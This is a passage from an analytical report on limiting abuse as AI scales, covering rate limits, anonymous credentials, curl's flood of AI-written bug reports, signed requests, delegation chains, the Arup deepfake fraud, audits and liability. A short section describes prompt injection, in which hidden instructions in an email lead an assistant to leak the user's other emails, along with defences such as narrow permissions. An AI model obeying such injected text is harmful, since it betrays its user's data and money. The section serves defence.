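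A 30-day minimum account age delays an attacker's first attack by a month, but an attacker who registers new accounts every day will then have a steady supply of accounts that are old enough. Honest newcomers also have to wait the full month. A phone check adds roughly the price of renting a number to the cost of each account, which deters a scammer only if that price is higher than what the account will earn.

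Identity checks make it harder for one person to run many accounts. Bugcrowd, which runs programs that pay outsiders to report security flaws, introduced a check after finding people who used several accounts to get around its penalties or spread out their submissions. It asks researchers for a live selfie and a passport, identity card or driver's license (*Verifying Your Identity*). The check establishes who is responsible for a report, but not whether AI wrote it. It also excludes people who lack these documents or have good reasons not to share them.

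Other proposals make each action use resources. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested that an email's sender should first have to complete a demanding computation, an idea now known as proof of work. The recipient's software can check the answer quickly. The computations would take negligible computing time for someone who writes a few emails, but an enormous amount for a spammer.

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to stop spammers who solve puzzles on other people's hacked computers. The two difficulty levels were similar, and data from a large internet provider indicated that at either level, many legitimate senders could not have kept up their normal volume of email.

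The scam example has the same problem. A message with a 0.1% chance of earning $200 is worth 20 cents on average. If an hour of processor time costs 5 cents, the puzzle has to take four hours to remove the profit, or 20 hours if AI raises the success rate to 0.5%. Even with the four-hour puzzle, an honest person who sends 10 messages a day would need 40 hours of processor time each day, while a criminal using hacked machines wouldn't pay for any.

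Proof of work can do better when combined with other rules. Adam Back, who was also working on such schemes, objected that the calculation left out a variant that requires work only when a sender first contacts someone, so that people who already correspond do none. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the numbers but brought many complications. He held that proof of work "cannot be a complete solution in itself." A service can also give easier puzzles to senders with a good record, but it then has to protect those records from Sybil attacks.

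Proofs of personhood limit each person to one credential, for example by scanning irises or having people vouch for each other at meetings. They only partly pass the swap test. Registration is attribution-dependent, because an AI agent that applies for its own credential is refused however well it behaves. But once a person has a credential, a website applies the same cap on accounts whether the person uses the credential or lets an agent use it. A service that only needs the cap could accept any party it can hold responsible, including a company, and count all of that party's agents together.

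People can also rent out their credentials. If a scammer pays $20 in rent and earns $30 from the account, the scam is still profitable. But once a service bans a credential, its owner can't easily get another, so each ban shrinks the supply and should raise the rent.

### Limiting use without identifying users

Many websites let people in without an account, so it's unclear what a limit should count. In its April 2026 essay rejecting the division into bots and humans, Cloudflare gives the example of a site that allows each visitor 10 requests a second but might allow 100 from a single network address, because many people may share that address through a VPN. To better guess which requests come from the same visitor, sites collect details of each visitor's browser and device, which advertisers can also use to track people.

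Cloudflare proposes judging behavior instead. A site might ask whether a search company's crawler sends back enough readers to justify its load, or whether a visitor is manipulating the ads. But judging behavior over time requires some record of past visits, which usually means being able to recognize the visitor.

Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which a system for governing access can have only two of three properties: decentralization, anonymity and accountability. The open web is decentralized and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return under a new name. "Log in with" buttons work across many sites and hold users accountable, but they reveal people's activity to another company. Combining anonymity with accountability would probably take common rules and someone to enforce them, and Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that achieves both for the same party. Operators of large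 crawlers that sign their requests avoid the problem because they don't mind being identified.

The trilemma is an observation about existing systems, and Cloudflare doesn't prove it. Douceur's result supports part of it, because accountability is weak when one party can use any number of names and no authority certifies them.

Anonymous credentials are Cloudflare's proposed way to get anonymity and accountability together. The version already in use is Privacy Pass, which works roughly as follows:

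1. A visitor's browser passes some check, such as solving a puzzle.
2. An organization called the issuer signs a batch of tokens for the browser without seeing their final form, much as someone might sign a sealed envelope through carbon paper.
3. The browser gives one token to a website, which verifies the issuer's signature and refuses any token that a visitor has already spent.

The token shows the website that the visitor passed the check, but neither the website nor the issuer can link the token to the visitor's earlier requests. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mainly for services that hide their users' network addresses.

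The system is too rigid to enforce most rate limits. If a visitor receives 100 tokens and starts misbehaving after using two, nobody can cancel the other 98. Websites also can't tell an issuer that its tokens keep turning up in attacks. Each visit also uses up a separate token.

Cloudflare is helping to develop two successors. With Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials, a browser would contact the issuer once and derive a fixed number of proofs for each website from a single credential. The website couldn't link the proofs to each other, but it could detect if the browser used the same one twice. Anonymous Credit Tokens more closely resemble an anonymous token bucket. The browser spends credits from a hidden balance and receives a new token for what remains. The website can return credits after a well-behaved request or withhold them after an abusive one, so it can respond to a visitor's history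 without identifying the visitor. Cloudflare cautions that network addresses, cookies and timing may still reveal who the visitor is.

Whether these credentials pass the swap test depends on the initial check. A token issued for solving a CAPTCHA keeps the CAPTCHA's requirement that the visitor be human, but a proof that a visitor has stayed under a limit works equally well for a person and an AI assistant.

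None of this cryptography eliminates Sybil attacks, because someone still has to decide who gets a credential. A visitor who collects one from each of 20 issuers has 20 times the intended limit, and a careless issuer could give credentials to anyone. Cloudflare wants websites to choose which issuers they trust, with no single gatekeeper. That would combine decentralization with anonymity and accountability, which its own trilemma rules out. Cloudflare calls decentralization mandatory but admits, "We don't yet know fully how to build it."

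Cloudflare also acknowledges that a system for proving one thing can easily be used to demand proof of others. A token might show that someone solved a puzzle today, but later require a device that its manufacturer vouches for, which would exclude people with older devices, or an Apple or Google account, which would exclude users of less common platforms. As a safeguard, Cloudflare proposes that anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser, run any operating system and still reach the web. It says development should stop if approval from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal.

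Its case for going ahead anyway is that websites already block shared addresses and demand logins, and that openly asking for proof is better than secretly profiling visitors. This comparison is reasonable for sites that would otherwise profile everyone, but weaker for sites that now ask for nothing and might start asking for proof once the tools are convenient.

### The flood of vulnerability reports

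Software projects under pressure have tried many of these rules. The best-known case is curl, a free program for transferring data, which its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates runs in up to 30 billion places. Outsiders send its maintainers reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker might exploit. A language model can write a report in minutes, but the maintainers still have to check it in case it is true. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports open-source JavaScript projects, writes that "Volunteer availability does not scale with report volume." Most of the senders mean no harm, but the maintainers' losses follow the same formula, measured in hours of work instead of dollars.

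*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts how curl first tried to deal with invalid security reports. About one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability, but by early 2026 Stenberg estimated that only one in 20 or 30 did. One convincing report from May 2025 discussed a function that did not exist in curl and included a faked debugging session. The project added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, and people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Public shaming helped somewhat, but banning reporters who used AI failed because they could open a new account the next day.

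The project then ended its bounty, which had paid between $500 and $10,000 per flaw. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested a deposit: $10 to submit a report, and $20 back if the flaw is real. A reporter would have to be right half the time to break even. At the old rate of one real flaw in six reports, the average reporter would have lost $6.67 per report, so the deposit could have driven away the people curl wanted to hear from.

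The false reports then largely disappeared, but curl's rules had little to do with it. In April 2026 Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* reported that 15–16% of submissions were confirmed vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI, although nearly all submissions now involved AI and their volume was about double that of 2025. When a reader asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed." Curl had in fact stopped paying for reports shortly before, which may have put off some careless reporters, but better AI models more likely explain so large an improvement.

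Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that by October, every one of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent. The maintainers therefore couldn't use AI involvement to judge whether a report was true. Banning AI-assisted reports would have thrown out every real vulnerability along with the mistakes. Those vulnerabilities would still have existed, and criminals with the same tools could have found them too.

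Accurate reports still take time to handle. By May the project was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to Stenberg's account in Willison (2026), *The pressure*. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would take no vulnerability reports in July except from customers with paid support contracts. He later called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The maintainers rested and worked on new features, and no emergency came up. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. A month without a known disaster is weak evidence that refusing reports is safe, especially since a serious flaw might come to light only later.

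The flood of reports resumed, with about 10 a day at one point in October. Under the maintainers' next rule, reporters have to post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, where anyone can help assess and fix them, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Over 90% of past submissions fell below the "high" level. The drawback is that attackers can read about these flaws before a fix is ready. Stenberg expected the change to spread the work among more people, not to reduce the total.

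It is too early to tell how well that has worked. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 21 November 2026 counted only eight new reports that week, none of them a confirmed vulnerability. But the maintainers had just handled 45 findings from a scanning program run by the AI company Anthropic, and the edition for 5 December mentions another 25. A strict cap per reporter would have delayed most of both batches, although curl had asked to join the program.

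Other organizations chose different rules. Node.js (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026) and GitHub (2026) set minimum scores on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports that rates people on their past submissions. Bugcrowd combined several measures, described in *Submission Limits for MBB Programs* and a post on its wider changes. Google paused most submissions to its open-source bug bounty until 2027 (Poireault, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, 2026).

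| Organization | Rule | What the rule concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Node.js | A reputation score of at least 1.0 | Quality of past reports |
| GitHub | A minimum reputation score in its public program | Quality of past reports |
| Bugcrowd | Five open reports at a time, with proven researchers exempt | Volume and quality |
| Bugcrowd | A CAPTCHA before every submission | Presence of a human |
| Google | No new reports to its open-source bounty until 2027, except on supply-chain flaws | Volume |

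Several of these rules apply whether or not someone used AI, even though AI prompted them. GitHub wanted fewer "low-effort and AI-generated reports," but a reputation score also penalizes careless reports written by humans. Google complained about automated submissions, most of them invalid, but its response also shut out careful human researchers. Bugcrowd's CAPTCHA does target automation, but it will do little to stop a person from pasting in a chatbot's report by hand.

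Reputation rules have to deal with newcomers, who have no record. Node.js at first let them send a limited number of reports. Anyone could get another allowance by creating another account, and the project withdrew it on 19 February 2026. New researchers now have to contact the security team through a chat service, so they can still report, but it takes more effort than it does for researchers the team knows. Bugcrowd's cap is easier on newcomers because a slot opens whenever the company finishes with a report, so someone with one good finding loses nothing.

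HackerOne also began requiring identity checks for paid programs between July and September. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that volume still reached a record that quarter, 130% higher than a year earlier. The checks may have kept out some repeat accounts, but they evidently didn't stop the growth. HackerOne also raised its capacity with its own AI agents, which now process close to half of all reports. The agents close clear-cut duplicates and spam, and a person reviews any closure that the researcher comments on. If AI makes reports less work to check as well as to write, a program can allow a higher limit.

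Curl has also capped proposed code changes, which AI has made easier to produce. Each contributor may have two open at once, and Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026 says the cap applies to people "whether they use AI or not." The cap hasn't kept newcomers away. By late November the project had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year, and many of the new contributors had at least some help from AI. Because the cap doesn't limit how many people can contribute, Stenberg, who welcomes the newcomers, now spends more of his time reviewing their work.

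## How can a system check that an action was authorized, whoever or whatever took it?

A rate limit does little to stop a thief who needs only one transfer. Before a large transfer, the system has to check that the request is authorized. This check requires action provenance, which is verifiable evidence of which credential authorized the action and under what permission. Content provenance, such as a camera's signature on a photograph, is evidence of how a recording or text was made. A company could prove that a video of its finance chief is genuine and still not know whether the finance chief may send $2 million to a new account without anyone else's approval. It could also safely pay an invoice that a chatbot wrote, if the right people had approved the payment.

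### Signed requests

Most requests on the web carry only weak evidence of who sent them. A program can name itself in a label called the user-agent string, but any other program can copy the label. Network addresses can mislead too, since cloud companies rent the same ones to many customers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose using cryptographic signatures instead. Their document is a working draft from the Web Bot Auth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The system works like this:

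1. The operator of an automated program creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The program signs each request with the private key. It includes the web address and an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours away.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. The website decides what to do with the request, for instance by applying a rate limit to everything signed under that address.

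A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed certain parts of the request. Meunier and Major stress that the signature does not show who operates the program, whether the program is benign or whether the request is authorized. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon one address and set up another.

The protection also depends on which parts of the request the program signs. A minimal signature covers the website's name but not the page or the content of the message. If someone intercepts a shopping assistant's signed request to view a basket, they could attach the signature to a request to place an order at the same site. The signature would verify until it expires, although the attacker would still need the shopper's login. The operator can prevent this by also signing the type of request, the page and a fingerprint of the message, but the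 draft leaves these optional.

A companion proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish their identity, purpose and expected request rate alongside their keys. A website could compare the stated rate with the traffic it receives, but it would have to trust the operator about the purpose.

Whether signed requests pass the swap test depends on how a site uses them. A site fails the test if it refuses every signed request because a program probably sent it, since it is then using the signature to detect bots. Slowing down one address because of the load it creates passes, because the site would do the same to a person using that key.

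### Permissions and delegation

After identifying the credential behind a request, a system has to look up what that credential allows. In a 1975 paper on computer security, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which each user and program should have only the permissions its task requires.

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant to buy groceries. If she gives it her password, it can also change her address, read her old orders and spend as much as her card allows. A narrower permission might let it spend up to $60 at one grocer by Friday, with delivery only to her home. A thief who steals that permission on Saturday can't use it, because it has expired.

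Rescorla recommends planning for the worst case, in which the AI model inside an agent is as malicious as possible. The damage then depends mainly on what the agent has the power to do. He acknowledges that the same powers make an agent useful. For example, a $60 spending limit blocks a $61 order, and a shopper tired of raising the limit may set it to $500 and forget about it.

Cryptographic delegation can make such permissions traceable from the person to the agent:

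1. The shopper's phone signs a statement that the holder of the assistant's key may spend up to $60 at this grocer until Friday.
2. The assistant signs the order with its own key and attaches her statement.
3. If the assistant passes part of the job to another program, it signs a second statement granting that program no more than it received, such as $20 for bread.
4. The grocer checks every signature and limit back to the shopper before accepting the order.

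The smallest limit in the chain applies, so the second program can spend $20, the lower of $60 and $20. The grocer would refuse its $40 order even though all the signatures are valid. The grocer also has to keep a running total, or the assistant could place two $60 orders under the same statement.

A valid chain proves that the shopper's credential granted a permission and which keys used that permission. It can't prove that she wanted this brand of coffee or understood what she was granting. If her phone was stolen while unlocked, the thief may have signed the first statement.

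Web Bot Auth does not provide such a chain. A request can carry several signatures, and one signer can sign over another's signature, but Meunier and Major caution that this proves only that the earlier signature was present. Delegation and consent are outside the draft's scope, so websites and agent developers would need to agree on a separate format for them.

### Signed releases and tamper-evident logs

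Software developers similarly sign each new version of a program, and the user's computer refuses an update if the signature doesn't match the file. A matching signature proves that someone with the developer's key approved exactly that file, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but it doesn't prove that the code is safe. In 2020, intruders put a backdoor into network-management software from the company SolarWinds before the company signed it, and customers' computers accepted the update as genuine. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring a second party to review the code and rebuild it independently before anyone can use the signing key.

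Logs record what each credential did, but an intruder or a dishonest employee may try to change them afterwards. A tamper-evident log links its entries using a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint:

fingerprintₙ = hash(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An outsider who saved the original fingerprint 100 can recalculate the chain and see that the new fingerprint 100 doesn't match. Someone who controlled every copy could rewrite the log from entry 40 onwards and leave no trace, so at least one copy must be kept outside their control.

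Web browsers already benefit from a public version of this idea, Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Cloudflare cites it as part of the governance that holds websites' servers accountable. Such a log proves that nobody has altered its entries since the outsider copied them, but not that the entries were true or that the system recorded every action. It also usually exposes a bad action only after it has happened.

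### Rules that require a second check

A system can require more than a valid credential. Separation of duties, for instance, splits a task so that no single party can complete it. One employee might add suppliers' bank details while another sends payments. If a criminal deceives only the second employee, the money can still go only to accounts the company has already approved.

Separate-channel confirmation means checking a request through contact details the company already had, such as a phone number in its own directory. A number in a suspicious email is useless for this, since a criminal may answer it. A delay before an irreversible step, such as the holds banks place on some payments, gives people time to make these checks.

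The value of two-person approval depends on how independent the two approvers are. Suppose a fraudulent request deceives each of them 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, it gets past both with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. But suppose the second approver simply follows the first half the time and makes an independent judgment otherwise:

0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.02625, or about 2.6%

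That is more than ten times as high. Adding a third approver, who copies the second approver half the time, would lower it only to about 1.4%. The company would gain far more by getting the second approver to judge independently.

The difference matters more when attempts take little effort. If a criminal uses AI to send 100 tailored requests, each with the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 22% at a 0.25% success rate and 93% at the higher rate. In practice, approvers might become suspicious long before the hundredth request.

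Two approvers can make the same mistake without ever communicating, for example if both rely on the same forged contract. Two AI approvers built on the same model might also fall for the same trick, so requiring two separate credentials doesn't guarantee two independent judgments.

### The Arup video call

In January 2024, criminals used a fake video conference to steal about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. The Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake* describes the case without naming the firm. An employee received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at the UK head office, inviting him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The fraudsters had made the video in advance from public clips, so there was no real interaction. They ended the meeting on a pretext and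 gave further instructions by instant message.

The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, according to Fortune (2024). The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that he made 15 transfers to five local accounts within a week. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Arup later confirmed to Fortune that the criminals had used fake voices and images, and said they had not compromised its internal systems.

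Several common rules could have helped, but not equally:

| Rule | Likely effect on the Arup fraud |
|---|---|
| Call head office on a known number before the first transfer | The real finance chief could have denied making the request |
| Get approval from a colleague who was on the same call | Little, because the same video could have deceived both |
| Get approval from someone who was not on the call | A better chance that someone would question the new accounts |
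| Delay every transfer by 24 hours | Without another check, only the last day's transfers would have been recoverable |

The first rule is the most useful because checking with head office eventually exposed the fraud, though the employee checked only after the fifteenth transfer. The Hong Kong Government did not discuss the firm's approval rules, so Arup may already have required such a check. If so, a promise of secrecy might have persuaded the employee to skip it. Payment software that held transfers until head office approved them with its own credential would have been harder to bypass by deceiving the employee.

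Reports differ on whether other real employees were involved. A police officer quoted in Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) said the criminals had impersonated everyone on the call except the victim. The Standard reports that the criminals also told other employees to attend. Both accounts could be true if those employees never joined or received separate calls. Either way, a company can't assume that a colleague's approval is independent when criminals may have contacted that colleague too.

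None of the rules in the table requires anyone to recognize a deepfake. The real finance chief would give the same answer on the phone whether the person in the video was a digital copy, an actor or a skilled mimic. Police advised the public to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head or answer a question, and either request would probably have exposed a recording. But The Standard quotes an officer saying that subordinates tend not to interrupt their bosses, and that scammers often leave as soon as they have given instructions. The head-turning test also becomes less useful as live deepfakes improve, and Rescorla writes that AI can already produce convincing ones from limited samples of a person's voice or face.

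The same problem appears in a larger fraud from 2026. The chief executive of a Singapore-based firm authorized a $36.3 million transfer after a WhatsApp call from scammers posing as the chairman, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO Into Transferring* (2026). He too discovered the fraud only after checking, when he asked about the supposed acquisition the money was for. Although he was senior enough to authorize the transfer, his seniority did not protect him from being deceived.

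Separate-channel confirmation also has weaknesses. Rescorla notes that people have no widely accepted, secure way to prove their identity to each other online. Phone companies can authenticate the number behind many calls, which offers some protection against impersonation, but a scammer may explain an unfamiliar number by claiming to have lost a phone. If a company accepts a weaker check in that case, criminals will learn to use the excuse. The company needs a backup procedure that is just as strict, such as contacting another senior person through the directory.

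Criminals may also impersonate the person who confirms a request. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports charges over an alleged scheme to steal about $129 million. A lawyer who appears to confirm an executive's request adds no security if the same criminals are impersonating both.

### When the authorized party is deceived

Checking a credential can't show whether its owner has been deceived. If Arup's employee had authority to make the 15 transfers, a system could have verified his login, permission and signature for each one and still sent all the money. A tamper-evident log would have accurately recorded the payments as authorized. Arup's chief information officer described the attack as "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*.

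AI agents have a similar weakness. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Nobody yet knows how to eliminate this risk. Rescorla gives the example of an email that causes an assistant summarizing it to leak the user's other emails. The assistant has the user's permission to read and send messages, so every credential check may pass.

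Narrow permissions limit the damage even after an agent has been misled. The grocery assistant might read a malicious product page and spend the shopper's whole $60 on olive oil, but it couldn't empty her account or send the oil to a stranger. An agent that only reads public web pages needs less protection than one that also has private files and can send messages, because the second agent could leak those files.

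A system can ask the user to confirm riskier actions, such as paying someone new. The confirmation screen has to take the amount and recipient directly from the pending transaction. If the agent writes the summary, a misled agent could describe a payment to a criminal as a payment to the grocer, and the user would approve it. The system should save confirmation requests for unusual or costly actions, since people who confirm every small purchase will soon stop reading.

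### AI agents that act for customers

Many agents have a real customer's permission to use a website, but the site's owner may not want them there. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is about whose permission counts. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a customer. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

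Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It could rely on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a platform could revoke another company's access even when users had voluntarily shared their credentials, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. On 9 March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon was likely to win and temporarily barred the assistant from customers' accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026).

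The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." On the facts before the court, it was therefore the customer, not Perplexity, who accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

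The decision concerns the meaning of "access" in these hacking laws and lifts only a temporary order, so it does not establish a general right to send an AI agent to any website. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and said that Amazon may still regulate customers' access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that customers themselves might now face legal claims. He also expects courts to examine how much an agent's provider does. The provider's part may be hard to separate from the user's, since Comet's assistant relies on instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as on its user.

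For security, a store can ask, as the court did, which customer is acting, and apply the same rules to the customer and the customer's agent. If a new delivery address requires confirmation through the customer's phone, the store should require it whether the customer or the agent makes the change.

Stores could also offer customers a separate, limited credential for an agent. This would be safer than letting the agent work inside a fully logged-in account, where it can do almost anything the customer can. The customer could cancel the credential without changing her password, and the store's records would show which credential was used for each order. The credential would allow only what she had authorized, whether an agent or a human assistant used it.

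Operators need to gain something from identifying their agents honestly, though. Cloudflare observes that some operators hide because they expect websites to block them. Perplexity had little to gain from a label that would have made its assistant easy to block. If stores reject every agent that signs its requests, only agents that don't sign will get through.

A website may still have a good reason to treat some agents differently. Cloudflare points out that AI agents can fetch a page's data without displaying the page, so a publisher that depends on advertising pays to serve the visit and earns nothing from it. The swap test doesn't require equal treatment here because the visit has different effects. The publisher could charge for access without ads, and charge people who use ad blockers the same price.

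## What can audits and liability do after the fact?

A valid credential can still authorize a fraudulent payment, as happened 15 times at Arup. Some harm will get past every advance check, and defenders can only respond afterwards. Auditors look for violations among actions that people or programs have already taken, and liability makes someone pay for the resulting harm. Neither requires knowing whether an AI was responsible, and both can prevent harm if people expect them.

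### Random audits

Suppose a company issues 50,000 refunds a year, some through clerks and some through an AI agent, and 1% of them break its rules. If an auditor checks n refunds at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the share of refunds that break the rules. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a proper refund, so 100 checks will all come up clean about 37% of the time. The auditor therefore finds a violation with probability 63%, or 95% with 300 checks. These figures would be almost the same if the company issued five million refunds, so audits stay affordable even when AI greatly increases the number of actions.

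Rare violations are much harder to find. If one refund in 1,000 is improper, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. If only one of the 50,000 payments is fraudulent, 300 random checks will miss it 99.4% of the time. A company should therefore check every very large payment and sample only the rest. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes every violation. If the auditor recognizes only half of them, the chance of finding one in 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

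An audit needs complete records, because the auditor can't select a refund that nobody recorded. One safeguard is to compare the total in the refund log with the money that left the company's bank account.

The selection also has to be unpredictable. If the auditor always checks refunds above $500, fraudsters will learn to ask for $499. Similarly, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) observe in *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of food safety, chemical accidents and pollution, that a factory may keep its surfaces clean only while an inspector is present. Checking routine habits can therefore take an almost continuous presence, while occasional visits are enough to check that the factory has installed refrigeration equipment. An auditor can avoid constant observation by choosing refunds at random after the company has issued them.

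Finally, the auditor must be able to judge the result without knowing who produced it. If customers must return the goods, the auditor can check for the goods with the name of the clerk or agent hidden. Otherwise the auditor might trust a colleague's work too easily or examine the AI's more harshly. Auditors also need a reason to report what they find. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private auditors probably have an incentive to be lenient with the firms that pay them, so the regulator must check the auditors too.

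A monthly audit may come too late for an automated system. In a month, a clerk who handles 40 refunds a day will issue about 800, while an agent that handles one every ten seconds will issue about 259,000. The company can solve this by basing audits on the number of actions instead of the calendar. If it checks a random 2% of refunds as they occur, a fraudster will make 50 improper refunds on average by the time one is checked, however fast they come. At $20 each, that limits the average loss to about $1,000.

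### When penalties deter

Catching violators discourages others only if the penalty outweighs what they hope to gain. The economist Gary Becker analyzed this choice in a 1968 essay, reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that people commit an offense if they expect it to be worth more to them than other uses of their time and resources. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, and who keeps the proceeds even if convicted, the condition for deterrence is

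probability of conviction × penalty > gain

If a scam brings in $10,000 and the chance of conviction is 2%, the penalty has to exceed $500,000.

A government that cared only about deterrence could make conviction almost certain and set penalties above the gain from the crime. But police, courts and prisons cost money, so Becker looked for the combination of conviction rate and penalty that minimizes the total cost of crime, enforcement and punishment. Severe penalties that few people face can save money, because raising a fine costs less than catching more offenders. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes, though, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on crime than the severity of the punishment. That evidence is from the 1960s and doesn't cover online fraud.

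Deterrence is weak against anonymous or foreign offenders because their chance of conviction is close to zero. Even in domestic cases, there may be no agency that will investigate. Victims of online scams complain that their cases are usually too small for a federal investigation but too difficult for local police, according to *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools* (Reddick, 2026). The bill, which the US House of Representatives passed on 15 September 2026, would let police spend existing federal grants on fraud analysts and on tools for tracing stolen cryptocurrency.

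Fines are a weaker deterrent for offenders with little money. A court can order someone with $3,000 to pay $500,000, but that person stands to lose only $3,000. Prison might deter them if the police can find them.

Automation can also make a fixed penalty too small. Suppose each improper refund brings in $2, and anyone who claims them is eventually caught and fined $5,000. Someone who submits 600 by hand before being caught gains $1,200 and loses money overall. Someone whose program submits 10,000 gains $20,000 and keeps $15,000 after paying the fine. A penalty for each violation would solve this without investigators having to determine whether a program was involved, as long as the offender could pay it.

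### Making an intermediary pay

When the offender is out of reach, the law can make an intermediary such as a bank, a social media platform or a software supplier pay instead. The usual argument is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, known as the least-cost avoider. A bank is easy to find and has enough money to pay, and the victim has a strong reason to report the loss. The bank also sees more scams than any one victim is likely to.

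Suppose a bank handles 100,000 first-time payments a month, and 100 of them are scams that cost $2,000 each. A check that costs the bank $1 per payment would stop 60% of the scams, preventing $120,000 in losses for $100,000. The bank would lose $100,000 by introducing the check if customers bear the losses from scams, but would save a net $20,000 if it has to repay them.

The least-cost avoider is sometimes someone other than the bank. At Arup, a phone call to head office could have stopped the fraud, and the company was better placed than its bank to require one. A software supplier can fix a flaw once for all its customers, but the volunteers behind a free program might stop publishing it if they were liable. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the principle to companies that host AI models. They would require these companies to monitor and report misuse, but they concede that nobody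 yet has a good understanding of how to allocate liability for it.

Intermediary liability can lead to over-blocking, because the intermediary pays for the harm it lets through but not for all the legitimate activity it stops. If the bank's check also takes 50 cents' worth of each customer's time, its full cost is $150,000, more than the $120,000 of harm it prevents. The bank would still introduce the check, since the customers' time doesn't appear in its accounts. Lawmakers can reduce over-blocking by limiting how long banks may delay a payment or by making them compensate customers for unjustified delays. Banks also have some reason to avoid annoying customers who could leave.

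Large penalties could lead platforms to remove lawful posts. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) describes a US bill that would make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work over unauthorized AI-generated replicas of people's voices and likenesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it on 18 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). If a platform thought a video had a 1% chance of leading to the full amount, it would expect to lose $7,500 by keeping it up, far more than most videos earn, so it might delete many lawful parodies. Liability under the bill also depends on whether AI made the replica, so a human impressionist's recording would apparently fall outside it.

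Customers may also become careless if they know the bank will repay them. To discourage this, the law can leave them with a small part of each loss or refuse repayment in cases of gross negligence. Customers have other reasons to be careful, since being deceived is distressing and repayment takes time. Experience with Britain's repayment rules has begun to show how careless people actually become.

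Banks may also pass the cost on to customers through higher fees. In the example, repaying every victim without the check would cost $2 per payment. With the check, the bank would spend $1.80, made up of $1 for prevention and 80 cents for the remaining losses, so it could charge less than a bank that only repays victims. Careful customers would still subsidize others, as they do with most insurance.

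Some customers will make false claims, perhaps by sending money to a friend and reporting a scam. AI can make the supporting documents more convincing, but the bank can trace where the money went and audit a random sample of claims. Deterrence also works better against these customers than against scammers, because the bank knows every claimant's name and address.

### Rules about methods, management and results

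A duty to repay losses lets the bank choose how to prevent them. A government could instead prescribe a method or require the bank to develop its own plan. Coglianese and Lazer classify regulations by the stage at which they intervene. Management-based rules govern how a firm plans, technology-based rules govern how it acts, and performance-based rules govern its results.

| Type of rule | Example for a bank | Where it works best | Main weakness |
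|---|---|---|---|
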